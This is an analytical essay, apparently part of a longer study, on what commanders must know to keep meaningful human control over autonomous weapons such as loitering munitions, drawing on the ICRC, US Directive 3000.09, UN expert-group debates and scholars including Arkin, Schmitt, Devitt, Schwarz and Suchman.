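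The comparison works well against the 2014 proposal, which would have ruled out most of the weapons in any arsenal. It is weaker as a defence of current practice, because armed forces may accept a weapon that nobody controls well. Horowitz and Scharre themselves cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003 and killed the pilots, as a real example of an error for which it may be hard to hold any human responsible. They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle or only a means of complying with the existing ones, and at what level of command someone has to exercise it.

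### How information reaches a pilot

Merel Ekelhof, who interviewed or spoke with more than 50 practitioners for research on targeting, described the division of labour in detail in a 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. The post gives Ekelhof's own view. In its example, an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain. The bombs use GPS to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. This is *deliberate targeting*, because the staff have had time to prepare. Armed forces use *dynamic targeting* for targets that appear unexpectedly or that they find too late to prepare for in this way.

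Most of the information enters the chain of command before take-off. Intelligence personnel, legal advisers and the commander examine the compound and approve it as a target before anyone considers which weapon to use. The pilot later receives a target package, which typically contains a description of the target, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended number and type of weapons, an estimate of the expected civilian harm, and a weather forecast. In this case the estimate is low, as long as the pilot applies the measures the planners chose to limit harm.

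The pilot then goes through six steps:

1. *Find.* The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The location comes from the package, so this is mostly navigation.
2. *Fix.* Sensors would normally confirm the identity of the target. Under these conditions the pilot typically gets no visual confirmation and relies on the earlier approval and the aircraft's systems, so no new information about the target enters.
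3. *Track.* A moving target would need constant updates, but the compound stays where it is.
4. *Target.* This step deals with the law, civilian harm and the risk to friendly forces. The staff have already considered all three, and the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact. Since the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again in flight.
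5. *Engage.* A computer suggests the best moment, and the pilot presses the release switch. This settles the exact time of the strike.
6. *Assess.* The pilot reports on the strike, but other people may have to find out what the bombs actually did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses the law. It is arguable whether the pilot exercises the informed judgement that meaningful human control requires, because the pilot presses a switch at a computer's suggestion but expects a particular effect on a known target and has received enough information to act lawfully. Ekelhof thinks this may be the wrong question and would ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. On this account, control is *distributed* across many people, and sometimes technologies, at different phases of the cycle. Rules that assume one decisive moment when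 somebody pulls a trigger would misdescribe how armed forces work, and Ekelhof warns that they could weaken existing law.

This view is persuasive as a description. A rule that the person releasing the weapon must know everything relevant would forbid a routine kind of strike, or make pilots repeat the staff's work from the cockpit, where they could only do it worse. But a strike on a fixed compound after weeks of preparation is a favourable case for the view. On a dynamic mission, the pilot may take off knowing only which area to patrol and for how long, and may strike without knowing the type of target or the context. The chain of command still has to supply the missing knowledge, in much less time. Quéguiner's account of emerging targets indicates that American estimates of civilian harm in Iraq in 2003 became much less reliable under that pressure.

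### Directive 3000.09

United States policy is based on a similar division of knowledge. The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and a new version in January 2023. Scharre led the working group that drafted the first version, according to the introduction to *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Scharre's commentary on the second. Horowitz headed the Pentagon office that presented the second version to reporters. The directive and the 2015 paper are therefore not independent support for the idea.

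The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires that weapons be designed to let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and doctrine must also provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other environmental and operational constraints, "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

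This safeguard covers timeframe and environment quite directly. A munition that could not finish searching the valley within the commander's two hours would have to stop or ask an operator, and without a radio link it could only stop. But the safeguard works only if the weapon can detect that it has passed a limit. False GPS signals could lead it out of the search area while its computer still placed it inside. The software's settings may also differ from the commander's intentions. A munition left set to four hours instead of two would still be within its settings in the third hour, but it would be acting against the commander's intentions. The directive relies on people to deal with such errors, and calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

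Keeping the munition within the set area and period also doesn't ensure that the commander knows what is there, so it could still destroy a farmer's harvester. Other parts of the directive are relevant to this, and they require different people to know different things. Testers must establish that the weapon functions as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Lawyers review its legality. The armed services must train commanders and operators to understand its limitations in realistic conditions. Commanders may use it only in ways that fit its design, testing and approval, and everyone who authorises, directs or operates it must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

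Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review a weapon again if a change to its software, intended targets or intended environment takes it outside what they approved. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects under an operator's supervision do not need this review, and the directive does not apply to mines.

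The directive's central phrase remains vague. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides it. It also criticised the change from "shall" to "will" in the requirements, because "shall" indicates a legal obligation. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz called the new version "not a major policy change" and pointed out that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon.

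There is a reasonable case for leaving the level open, since supervising a ship's missile defence and planning a search over farmland are very different tasks. But a commander cannot tell from the word "appropriate" whether the information about the valley is good enough. The ICRC's requirement of reasonable foresight leaves a similar gap, although it at least specifies what the user must try to foresee.

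The text may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. In late July Just Security, an online law and policy journal, still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's adoption of AI and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor their operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition concerns control of a system that is already running, and doesn't specify what people must know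 before they activate it.

### Governments that want flexible control

Several governments and alliances have chosen similarly open wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the British defence ministry refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Phrases such as "meaningful human control" can hide large differences between the states that support them. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, imagines three such states. The first requires an informed person to approve each action of the weapon, the second requires only an operator who can veto its actions, and the third considers the original programming sufficient control. Crootof sees some benefit in this vagueness, because governments often find it easier to agree on a broad principle first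 and work out its content later.

The September 2026 report of the Group of Governmental Experts followed that pattern. Türkiye denied that the text calls for constant, direct control and put on record that it does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Its delegate gave self-protection and navigation as examples, according to a United Nations transcript. Read broadly, this could cover the munition in the valley, because the commander has authorised its area, period and type of target. Greece wanted control to operate under an appropriate human chain of command, according to another United Nations transcript. The following week Italy described human judgement and control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly", according to the United Nations record of the preparatory meeting for the review conference.

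Türkiye rejects constant, direct control, but the ICRC does not ask for it either. The ICRC's argument is about foresight before activation, so a government could agree with Türkiye that nobody has to steer the weapon and still hold that somebody must know a great deal about the valley. Italy's word "indirectly" is a greater challenge to the ICRC's position, since it could cover a general who has only approved the rules of engagement.

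Critics have sought more precise wording. In its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots responded to the draft's mention of a "chain of human command and control" by insisting that such chains must always be human, and that there can be no meaningful responsibility without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", and to keep an assurance that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters.

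If the chain of command is to hold the information, it matters a great deal whether the software can change the limits of an attack after staff have checked them. The staff may have checked one stretch of road for one type of tank. If the software then extends the area or adds another type of vehicle, their checks no longer cover the attack that takes place. According to the United Nations record, France named limits on such changes among the elements missing from the adopted report. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, and Mexico would have liked a clearer definition of both.

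### Whether the information ever comes together

Dividing knowledge among many people creates a risk that nobody combines it. Suppose an intelligence officer knows that farmers in the valley are using tracked harvesters, and a test engineer knows that the munition's target profile covers any large, hot engine on tracks. A lawyer has approved the munition for use against tanks. The commander knows that the tanks are due in the afternoon and activates the munition. Together, these people know enough to foresee the death of a harvester driver, but none of them knows about both the harvesters and the target profile.

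Horowitz and Scharre can answer this with their second component, which requires operators to know enough to ensure that their own action is lawful. The commander activates the weapon, and nobody can tell whether that is lawful without knowing what the weapon responds to and what is in the valley. The commander may get these facts from the officer and the engineer, but has to ask for them. On this reading, the view is close to Article 36's condition that someone, at some point, must bring the outcome, the technology and the context together in an informed judgement.

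The paper also allows a looser reading, in which each person answers only for their own part. The officer reported accurately, the engineer tested properly, the lawyer reviewed the question put to them, and the commander followed procedure. Nobody would then have to answer for the driver's death. Horowitz and Scharre want their definition to prevent this kind of accountability gap, so they have good reason to prefer the stricter reading.

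Whether the chain of command as a whole can hold the information is tied to the unsettled question of which level must exercise control. Crootof observes that the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack and the person who carries it out each exercise a different kind of control, and that there is no agreement on which of them must have it. Crootof warns that a poorly trained and uninformed person who pushes a button whenever a red light comes on is a "human rubber stamp", and probably a legal and moral scapegoat as well. The F-16 pilot does not fit this description, because the people who approved the compound as a target had studied it and the target package gives the pilot their conclusions.

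Armed forces could not simply reuse the same procedure for an autonomous weapon. The staff in Ekelhof's example can approve the compound before anyone picks a bomb, because the choice of bomb does not affect which building is the target. The munition's target profile, however, helps determine what it hits. The people who approve an attack on "tanks" therefore need both the engineer's and the officer's knowledge at that stage. An army could arrange this, for instance by putting the tested target profile in the same file as the survey of the valley, but a chain of command that works well for bombs has not yet solved this practical problem.

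Software might help to solve this problem. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports, so an officer's observation about harvesters could reach everyone who needs it. Software might also remove some of the people involved. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, estimates that a single strike by a small attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, typically including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack.

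The CSIS paper predicts that such software will soon select targets and decide on strikes without an operator, and recommends that the directive treat it as a weapon system in its own right. If this happens, people will no longer carry out some of the checks that make distributed control plausible. Ekelhof's definition allows for technologies to share control, but a program that passes a target along does not take responsibility for it as a legal adviser does. The paper favours faster adoption of these systems, so this concern is not limited to their opponents.

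### Whether anyone has chosen the target

The F-16 example is limited in a more basic way, because other people chose and studied the compound, even though the pilot knows little about it. In the valley, nobody has chosen the tank that the munition will hit, and neither the analyst nor the general knows where it will be at the moment of the strike. The chain of command as a whole therefore lacks this information, however many people it includes.

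The chair of the Group of Governmental Experts made a similar distinction in September 2026 when explaining the report's description of these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, a "specific group of targets" means a group that the personnel behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets within which the system determines what to engage is not such a group, so a weapon that works this way still falls under the description.

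One reply is that the chain of command can choose the formation, since the staff have identified the enemy company in the valley from intelligence. If the munition could strike only that company's tanks, its user would be in much the same position as the F-16 pilot. But its settings specify a *type* of tank, so it would also strike a captured one with friendly soldiers inside. The commander can reduce this risk by waiting until a scout has seen the company enter the valley and then activating the munition for ten minutes. The tanks that fit the profile during those ten minutes will probably be the ones the staff chose, but over two days they may well not be.

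Horowitz and Scharre could also point to the defensive systems in at least 30 countries, whose operators do not choose each incoming missile either. These systems show that people can control a weapon without choosing each target. They are weaker evidence about a search over farmland, because they mostly operate where few civilian objects resemble the threat, and with a supervisor who can switch them off.

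A better reply is that the law does not require anyone to know which tank will be hit. If everything in the valley that could match the profile is a lawful target, and no strike would cause excessive civilian harm, the commander can judge the attack without that knowledge. This seems right, but the ICRC asks for much the same judgement about all the possible strikes. The remaining disagreement is mainly about who may hold the supporting information. The case for letting the whole chain of command hold it is strong, because a commander does not need to count the houses personally if a competent officer has counted them and reported the result.

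People in the chain of command can also learn more after the attack has begun. With the Yugoslav convoy in 1999, the planners could act on their doubts because aircrews could receive the order. If the staff in the valley learn an hour after activation that families have returned to the village, they can still warn a pilot, but they cannot act on the news if the munition has no radio link.

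## Two further views: the weapon can know more than its user, or no one can know enough

Even without a radio link, the munition's cameras might pick up the families returning to the village. The munition will be above the road when a tank arrives, while the commander's last report on the valley may be hours old. Optimists about autonomous weapons therefore argue that the user's ignorance at activation matters less if better information becomes available just before the strike. Pessimists doubt that cameras and software can supply the knowledge that control requires, or that people working inside fast and complex systems could use it.

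### What a machine might notice that a soldier would miss

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has been an influential advocate of the optimistic view. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that robots could eventually follow the law better than human soldiers do, and that this would save civilian lives, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly in war.

Arkin gives six reasons, four of which concern information. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while a target's identity is uncertain, when a frightened soldier might shoot. It could carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls. It could combine data from many remote sensors and intelligence sources faster than a person could. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already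 believe. This tendency may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The other two reasons are that robots feel no anger or fear, and that soldiers might behave better if robots in their unit could report violations.

Arkin's benchmark, the conduct of human soldiers, is low. In a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10% of soldiers and marines surveyed in Iraq said they had mistreated non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all of them should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants.

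These figures are a good reason not to idealise human judgement, but they have little bearing on the valley. The survey covered the conduct and attitudes of troops who dealt with civilians face to face, not how often they mistook a harvester for a tank. A commander who spends two days choosing a munition's settings is also in a very different position from an angry private on patrol. The survey best supports using robots against people at close range, which is the use that the ICRC most wants to ban and the hardest one for sensors.

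Arkin acknowledged that, in 2010, engineers still had to turn the law into rules that a machine could apply in real time, keep the machine's behaviour within those rules, build software that could tell combatants from non-combatants, and make clear who was responsible for a robot's mission. He thought it too early to say whether the project would succeed.

Better sensors would not answer the objection that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical article, examines this objection after following two rounds of argument between Arkin and the critics. It finds the objection's foundations weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a prohibition.

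### Deciding in advance how much doubt and harm to accept

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, makes the legal case. His paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) responds to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

Schmitt separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. The Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the war of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so launching them at cities was unlawful. Iraq could still have used them lawfully against troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a combatant may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert if its user can confine it to that area. A weapon intended for use against people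 in cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell civilians from combatants.

The ICRC could accept much of this, since it also wants to keep these weapons away from civilians. Schmitt goes further and argues that some autonomous weapons could operate lawfully where civilians are present. Modern sensors can measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify its type of propulsion and intercept its communications. Some could watch a possible target for a long time and allow an attack when it is relatively isolated. This is an advantage over relying on what the commander knows at activation, because a tank that is beside a house at two o'clock may be alone on the road ten minutes later, and nobody could have picked that moment in advance.

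The law's rules on doubt and proportionality require judgement, and Schmitt's solution is for people to exercise it beforehand and set thresholds. The software would estimate the probability *p* that an object is a lawful target and the civilian harm *h* that a strike would cause. The operator would set a minimum probability *p*<sub>min</sub> and a maximum harm *h*<sub>max</sub>. In simplified form, the weapon could strike only if

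*p* ≥ *p*<sub>min</sub> and *h* ≤ *h*<sub>max</sub>.

The operator would choose both limits to suit the circumstances, since a reasonable attacker accepts more doubt in the middle of a battle than in a quiet area. An operator who allowed an unreasonable degree of doubt would be carrying out an indiscriminate attack.

Armed forces already use a formal method to estimate civilian harm, based on a weapon's precision and blast, the structure of nearby buildings and the likelihood that people are inside. Schmitt thinks a machine could usually do this about as reliably, because the method already depends heavily on algorithms. Military advantage is harder to assess, and in 2013 Schmitt thought it unlikely that machines would soon do it well. But a person could set a very conservative maximum for the civilian harm acceptable in destroying one tank, and let the software adjust it for specified circumstances.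 The software might permit more harm, for example, if the tank was part of a large concentration or was heading towards the front.

The thresholds would help with the earlier example of the house on one of twenty stretches of road, where a strike would kill six people. If the commander set a maximum of two civilian deaths, a munition that detected the family would not strike on that stretch, and the commander would not need to know in advance where the house was. But if the sensors missed people indoors half the time, the strike would still have a one in forty chance of killing all six. The commander therefore needs to know how often the sensors miss people, which depends on the walls, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures.

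Schmitt's proposal thus weakens the ICRC's argument but does not defeat it. Reliable thresholds would leave the user fewer possible strikes to judge, so the user would need to know less about the valley, though more about the weapon.

Letting the software adjust the limit on civilian harm is the most doubtful part of the scheme. If the software misidentified a group of harvesters as a concentration of tanks, the same error would give it a false target and raise the number of bystanders it was allowed to kill.

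According to Schmitt, an attacker must supplement the weapon's sensors with any other source that would measurably improve identification, if using it is feasible. The attacker might, for instance, send a drone to narrow down the enemy's location before launch. The law does not demand perfection from people or machines. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones, even after a close visual pass, and shot them down. More recently, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

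### Advance control directives

A commander who sets two thresholds has still specified very little about what the weapon should do as the situation changes. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a fuller document, the *advance control directive*. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

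Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from the mismatch between the speed of machines and the speed of human thought. Some systems act too fast for anyone to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle on a long patrol, do so little for so long that their supervisors stop paying attention. People cannot speed up careful moral reasoning much, so Devitt proposes doing it before the operation. A commander would work through possible events with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. Simulators would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so people could examine their decisions at a human pace.

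The resulting directive would contain:

1. a general description of the system, including its range, speed, sensors and vulnerabilities;
2. the conditions in which it may operate, such as terrain and weather;
3. the types of mission and the parameters that the directive authorises;
4. the legal and other rules that apply;
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
6. who is responsible for which functions, from the manufacturer to the commander and subordinates;
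7. safety procedures;
8. what to do with a damaged system and how to recover it;
9. what the system must record for later review.

Devitt leaves the details to each state. The list covers most of what a commander would need to think about. It doesn't mention a target profile or an expiry time by name, but states would presumably include both among the mission parameters.

During the mission, the system would compare its sensor data with the information and scenarios in the directive. It would then carry out the actions authorised for the situation it had identified, and could take no others. It would keep a record for the commander until communications resumed. If the directive prohibited strikes within 200 metres of people, and the munition detected the returning families, it would not strike.

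Events outside the directive are harder to handle. If the munition detects a column of vehicles unlike anything in its scenarios, it needs a default response. Devitt does not prescribe one for every system, though commanders would have to know a system's halting conditions. The safest rule is probably the one in the US directive, to stop or ask an operator. In open country, stopping may only mean missing a target. But if a ship's missile defence stopped whenever it detected something new, the crew could be killed, so the commander's decision also has to cover the default.

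A default does not help if the weapon detects nothing unusual. Captured tanks with friendly soldiers inside would look like any others, and the munition would destroy them while following the directive exactly. Devitt recognises this kind of problem and gives an example in which software reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck, but the object is a set of cardboard wheels made to fool the sensor. The percentage measures how well the data fit the software's model, which may not match the world. Devitt adds that it may be very difficult, perhaps impossible in general, for software to detect when its own output is untrustworthy.

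The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and the conversations rarely cover enough possibilities. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for. This is a fair point, but relatives and doctors interpret a medical directive at the bedside, a further safeguard that an unsupervised munition lacks.

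The proposal is still useful for allocating responsibility. Patients do not give valid consent if their doctors withhold important facts, and Devitt applies the same principle to commanders. A commander who signs a directive without the relevant facts about the deployment cannot take full moral responsibility for it. Like the ICRC, Devitt requires the commander to be well informed before activation.

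### What officials say about reliability

At the preparatory meeting for the review conference in September 2026, Russia's delegate defended autonomous weapons, saying that they already offered big advantages and could "significantly reduce" negative effects in the context of humanitarian law, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. The delegate gave no figures or examples, and added that Russia saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions or prohibitions.

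At the same meeting, the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts said the agreed measures to reduce risk depend on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood" in different circumstances. A state that expects the weapons to reduce harm should therefore be able to explain where and against what targets they would do so, and compared with which alternative.

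Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, was more careful in 2021. He said that misidentified targets were the biggest cause of inadvertent attacks and offered the "hypothesis", still "to be proven", that AI would improve identification. He thought this made pursuing the hypothesis a moral imperative. That is a good argument for research and testing, but it does not justify activating a particular weapon before tests have shown that it works.

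A large language model or other general-purpose AI that could interpret a whole scene might recognise a surrender that a simple heat profile would miss. Success at other tasks is weak evidence that it could do this, so it would need testing on this task, under battlefield conditions and against an enemy trying to deceive it. Some officers want people to keep control in the meantime. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by an American major, argues that the Department of Defense should have meaningful human control of AI.

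### Human judgement inside fast systems

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021) that people who work inside AI-enabled weapon systems gradually lose the conditions they need for moral judgement. Schwarz thus questions a common assumption in these debates, that a weapon is a tool and leaves its user's judgement unchanged. Schwarz applies this argument even to systems that only recommend targets. One American project for ground vehicles, for example, aimed to find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand, while leaving a person to choose among "objects of interest".

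Schwarz describes three limits on human judgement. The *cognitive* limit is that people under time pressure reason quickly and automatically and tend to trust a computer's answer, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help, but points out that frequent software updates can change a system after its operators have learned how it behaves.

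The *epistemic* limit concerns what the software represents and what people can find out about it. Software can process only what somebody has turned into data, and hostility or allegiance is much harder to label than a chair or a cat. People may also misunderstand what the software has learned, as with a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An officer who receives a questionable order from a human superior may know something about that person's training and prejudices, and can decide whether to challenge the order. With an opaque recommendation, the officer has much less information for making that decision. Schwarz therefore argues that it is not enough to know what outcome someone has specified for the system.

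The *temporal* limit is the speed at which machines act. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine worked faster than its makers could follow, they might not realise until too late that they should turn it off. Some ship defences now complete an engagement within seconds. It can also take a long time to find out what happened. In 2010, high-frequency trading algorithms cut the Dow Jones share index by about 600 points within minutes, and it took years to establish the cause.

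Schwarz adds that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. Schwarz therefore doubts that meaningful moral control over these weapons is possible, but still values the legal concept as a way to keep a minimum of human involvement.

The argument is strongest against the idea that a supervisor with a few seconds to act can make up for missing information. It is weaker when applied to the commander in the valley, who may have days to think before activating the weapon. Devitt's directive is meant to provide that time. But if the weapon uses an opaque neural network, a commander could study the directive for a week without learning which features of a vehicle will trigger a strike. How serious this problem is depends on the weapon. Anyone can understand a landmine's pressure switch, so its user lacks little information except who will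 step on it.

### The military ideal of complete knowledge

Armed forces often describe the knowledge they want as "situational awareness", which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In *Imaginaries of omniscience*, Lucy Suchman (2022), who studies the relations between people and machines, traces how the US military has pursued this ideal since the Cold War. She argues that military planners treat ambiguity as noise and expect better processing to extract a clear signal from it. But sometimes the situation itself is ambiguous. A man with a rifle outside a village may be a fighter or someone guarding his goats, and a sharper picture of the rifle will not show which he is.

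American forces tried to build such a system during the Vietnam War. In Operation Igloo White, they placed sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a North Vietnamese supply route, and ran the operation from a distant command centre. According to Suchman, official claims of success were far more positive than the accounts of independent observers and soldiers on the ground. The US military later built much larger surveillance networks, which now produce more data than it can turn into usable information.

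Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, applies this criticism to claims of precision, distinguishing how accurately a weapon hits its designated target from whether the target was correctly designated. A missile can strike the chosen truck to within a metre and still kill a family if the people who chose the truck were wrong about who was inside. Suchman gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. People labelled 150,000 images for it in 38 categories, one of them reportedly "ISIS pickup truck". A camera can record the shape of a pickup, but the shape does not show whether the truck belongs to an armed group. A person has to judge that, and software trained on the labels will repeat any mistakes in the judgement.

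Suchman's strongest evidence comes from the American air war against Islamic State. The journalist Azmat Khan and colleagues analysed more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The records showed that the military had failed to detect civilians, investigate at the scene and learn from its errors. Khan also spent five years investigating on the ground and found death rates far above the official ones. Suchman concludes that the cause was not a lack of sensors or access to information.

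Arkin could use the same evidence, because people chose those targets and made the mistakes. Suchman objects that such reasoning treats each human failure as a reason for more automation, even though the automated systems inherit the same categories and assumptions. Her objection seems right where the training data come from the military's own records. If nobody recorded that civilians were in a building, software cannot learn from that record to recognise signs of their presence. The objection is less convincing for physical characteristics that engineers can test independently, such as a missile's radar reflection.

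Suchman also gives a reason to doubt that better information will automatically reduce harm. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli military used software in Gaza to produce targets faster while loosening its limits on expected civilian casualties. A military spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". The software supported human decisions, so the case is not direct evidence about autonomous weapons. But it shows that an armed force can use more information to attack more targets, a possibility that Russia's claim leaves out.

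### How practice can lower the standard

Even if states agreed today on what users must know, they might come to accept less over time. In their report *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts study this process in air defence, where armed forces have used automated functions for decades. They catalogued automation and autonomy in 28 systems and examined several well-known accidents. In Bode's summary, the development, testing and use of these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations and set a problematic precedent for what counts as control. Drone Wars UK, which collaborated on the report, cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems, so the precedent matters to many governments.

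The standard of human control can fall without any government announcing a lower one. For example, engineers automate one task because incoming missiles are too fast for people, and the operator stays at the console. The armed forces call this human control, and when they introduce a more autonomous system, they compare it with the one already in service. Each step may look small and sensible, but the operator eventually has little time or information to question the machine.

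This is a serious problem for Horowitz and Scharre, who derive their standard of control from the weapons that armed forces already use. If practice has been getting worse, the standard will fall with it. The same could happen with loitering munitions. An armed force might say that an operator "supervises" the munition, as on a ship, even though the operator is watching a long search over roads with civilian traffic and may lose the radio link.

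Well-known accidents cannot show how often operators control weapons successfully, nor can a catalogue of systems show whether less automation would have saved more lives. A ship's crew facing a supersonic missile may have no better option than to rely on automation. But Bode and Watts do establish that governments cannot treat long use of a weapon as proof that people control it well.

### What each side would have to show

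Some optimists draw the opposite conclusion from Schwarz's argument: if people judge badly in the last seconds before a strike, it may be better to leave them out at that point. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, argues that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, citing ship defences that respond at superhuman speed. It warns that an illusion of control can distract from other solutions. Schwarz could accept that the machine performs better in this case and still ask who takes moral responsibility for the strike. The optimists' best answer is the person who activated the weapon, but that person then needs the knowledge that Devitt and the ICRC demand.

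The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has debated Schwarz and other critics over how optimistic to be about the technology and how to compare people with machines. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) doubts that the two sides will ever agree on the potential of these weapons. They could still agree on what would count as evidence about a particular weapon.

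The optimists would have to show that the sensors and software of the munition in the valley identify tanks and civilians at least as well as the best feasible alternative, which might be a drone with a human operator, and not just as well as a tired soldier. They would have to show this in the valley's conditions and against an enemy who uses decoys. The munition would also have to stop when events fell outside what its user had authorised, and the user would need good evidence of all this before activating it. Arkin and Schmitt explain how such a weapon might work, but neither shows that one exists.

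An argument based only on the uncertainty of war would also rule out howitzers, so the pessimists would have to show that an autonomous weapon adds uncertainty that its user cannot reduce to an acceptable level by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time or a simpler target. They probably cannot show this for a gun that defends a ship on the open sea. Their case is much stronger against a weapon that searches a town for fighters, where a person's status depends on facts that no sensor measures.

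If neither side can prove its case for a given weapon, the uncertainty counts against using it. The law requires the user to have a reasonable basis for an attack, so a user who cannot find out whether the munition recognises harvesters has a reason not to activate it.

### Five questions that divide the four views

1. *Ageing information.* How soon does the user's knowledge go out of date after activation? The ICRC would limit the time, and supporters of shared control would have the chain of command keep gathering news. Arkin and Schmitt expect sensors to fill the gap, while Schwarz doubts that people can act on late information in a fast engagement.
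2. *Knowledge of place.* Can anyone know an area and its people well enough to judge all the strikes that might happen there? The ICRC thinks so only under narrow conditions. Horowitz and Scharre would let the user rely on other people's knowledge, the optimists would add the weapon's own observations, and Suchman argues that more surveillance can leave the most important facts unknown.
3. *Target descriptions.* Does the weapon respond to what the commander means to attack, and to nothing else? All four views need an answer, but they disagree about whether it is enough to restrict targets to objects such as tanks, to have specialists test the profile, or to build better recognition software. For Suchman, some categories contain judgements that no sensor can check.
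4. *Human use of information.* Will commanders and operators understand what they receive, and question it when they should? Horowitz and Scharre rely on training and good design. Devitt would move the thinking to an earlier and calmer time, but Schwarz expects complex systems to weaken the judgement that both proposals need.
5. *Limits as a substitute.* Can restrictions on area, time and targets make up for what the user does not know? The ICRC's position depends on them, and governments that favour flexible control would rather set them case by case. Schmitt would allow the weapon to work among civilians if it observed thresholds for doubt and harm. The pessimists have to explain why even a small area and a few minutes would leave too much unknown.

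## Timeframe: how quickly information goes out of date after activation

Suppose the commander in the valley activates the munition for two hours, starting at one o'clock. A drone last flew over the road at noon, and a patrol last walked through the village on Monday. Article 36 notes that information about the context of an attack loses accuracy and relevance over time, but doesn't say how fast. That depends on what the information is about. Tanks can drive away and civilians can arrive within minutes. Even if nothing in the valley moves, the tank crews may surrender or the two governments may agree to a ceasefire, removing the reason for the attack.

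Information starts to go out of date at the last observation, not when the weapon is activated. A commander who relies on Monday's report about the village is using information that is several days old, even if the munition is active for only ten minutes.

### How far a target can move

A scout sees a vehicle and then loses sight of it. If the vehicle can travel at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it may be anywhere in a circle of radius *vt*, which has an area of

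*A* = π*v*²*t*².

A target moving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 79 km² after ten minutes and 2,827 km² after an hour. Doubling the time quadruples the area. Navies have long reasoned this way. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) on finding ships beyond the horizon gave a reconnaissance drone a circular search area with a radius of an initial 100 miles plus the distance the target could travel, at its estimated speed, before the drone arrived.

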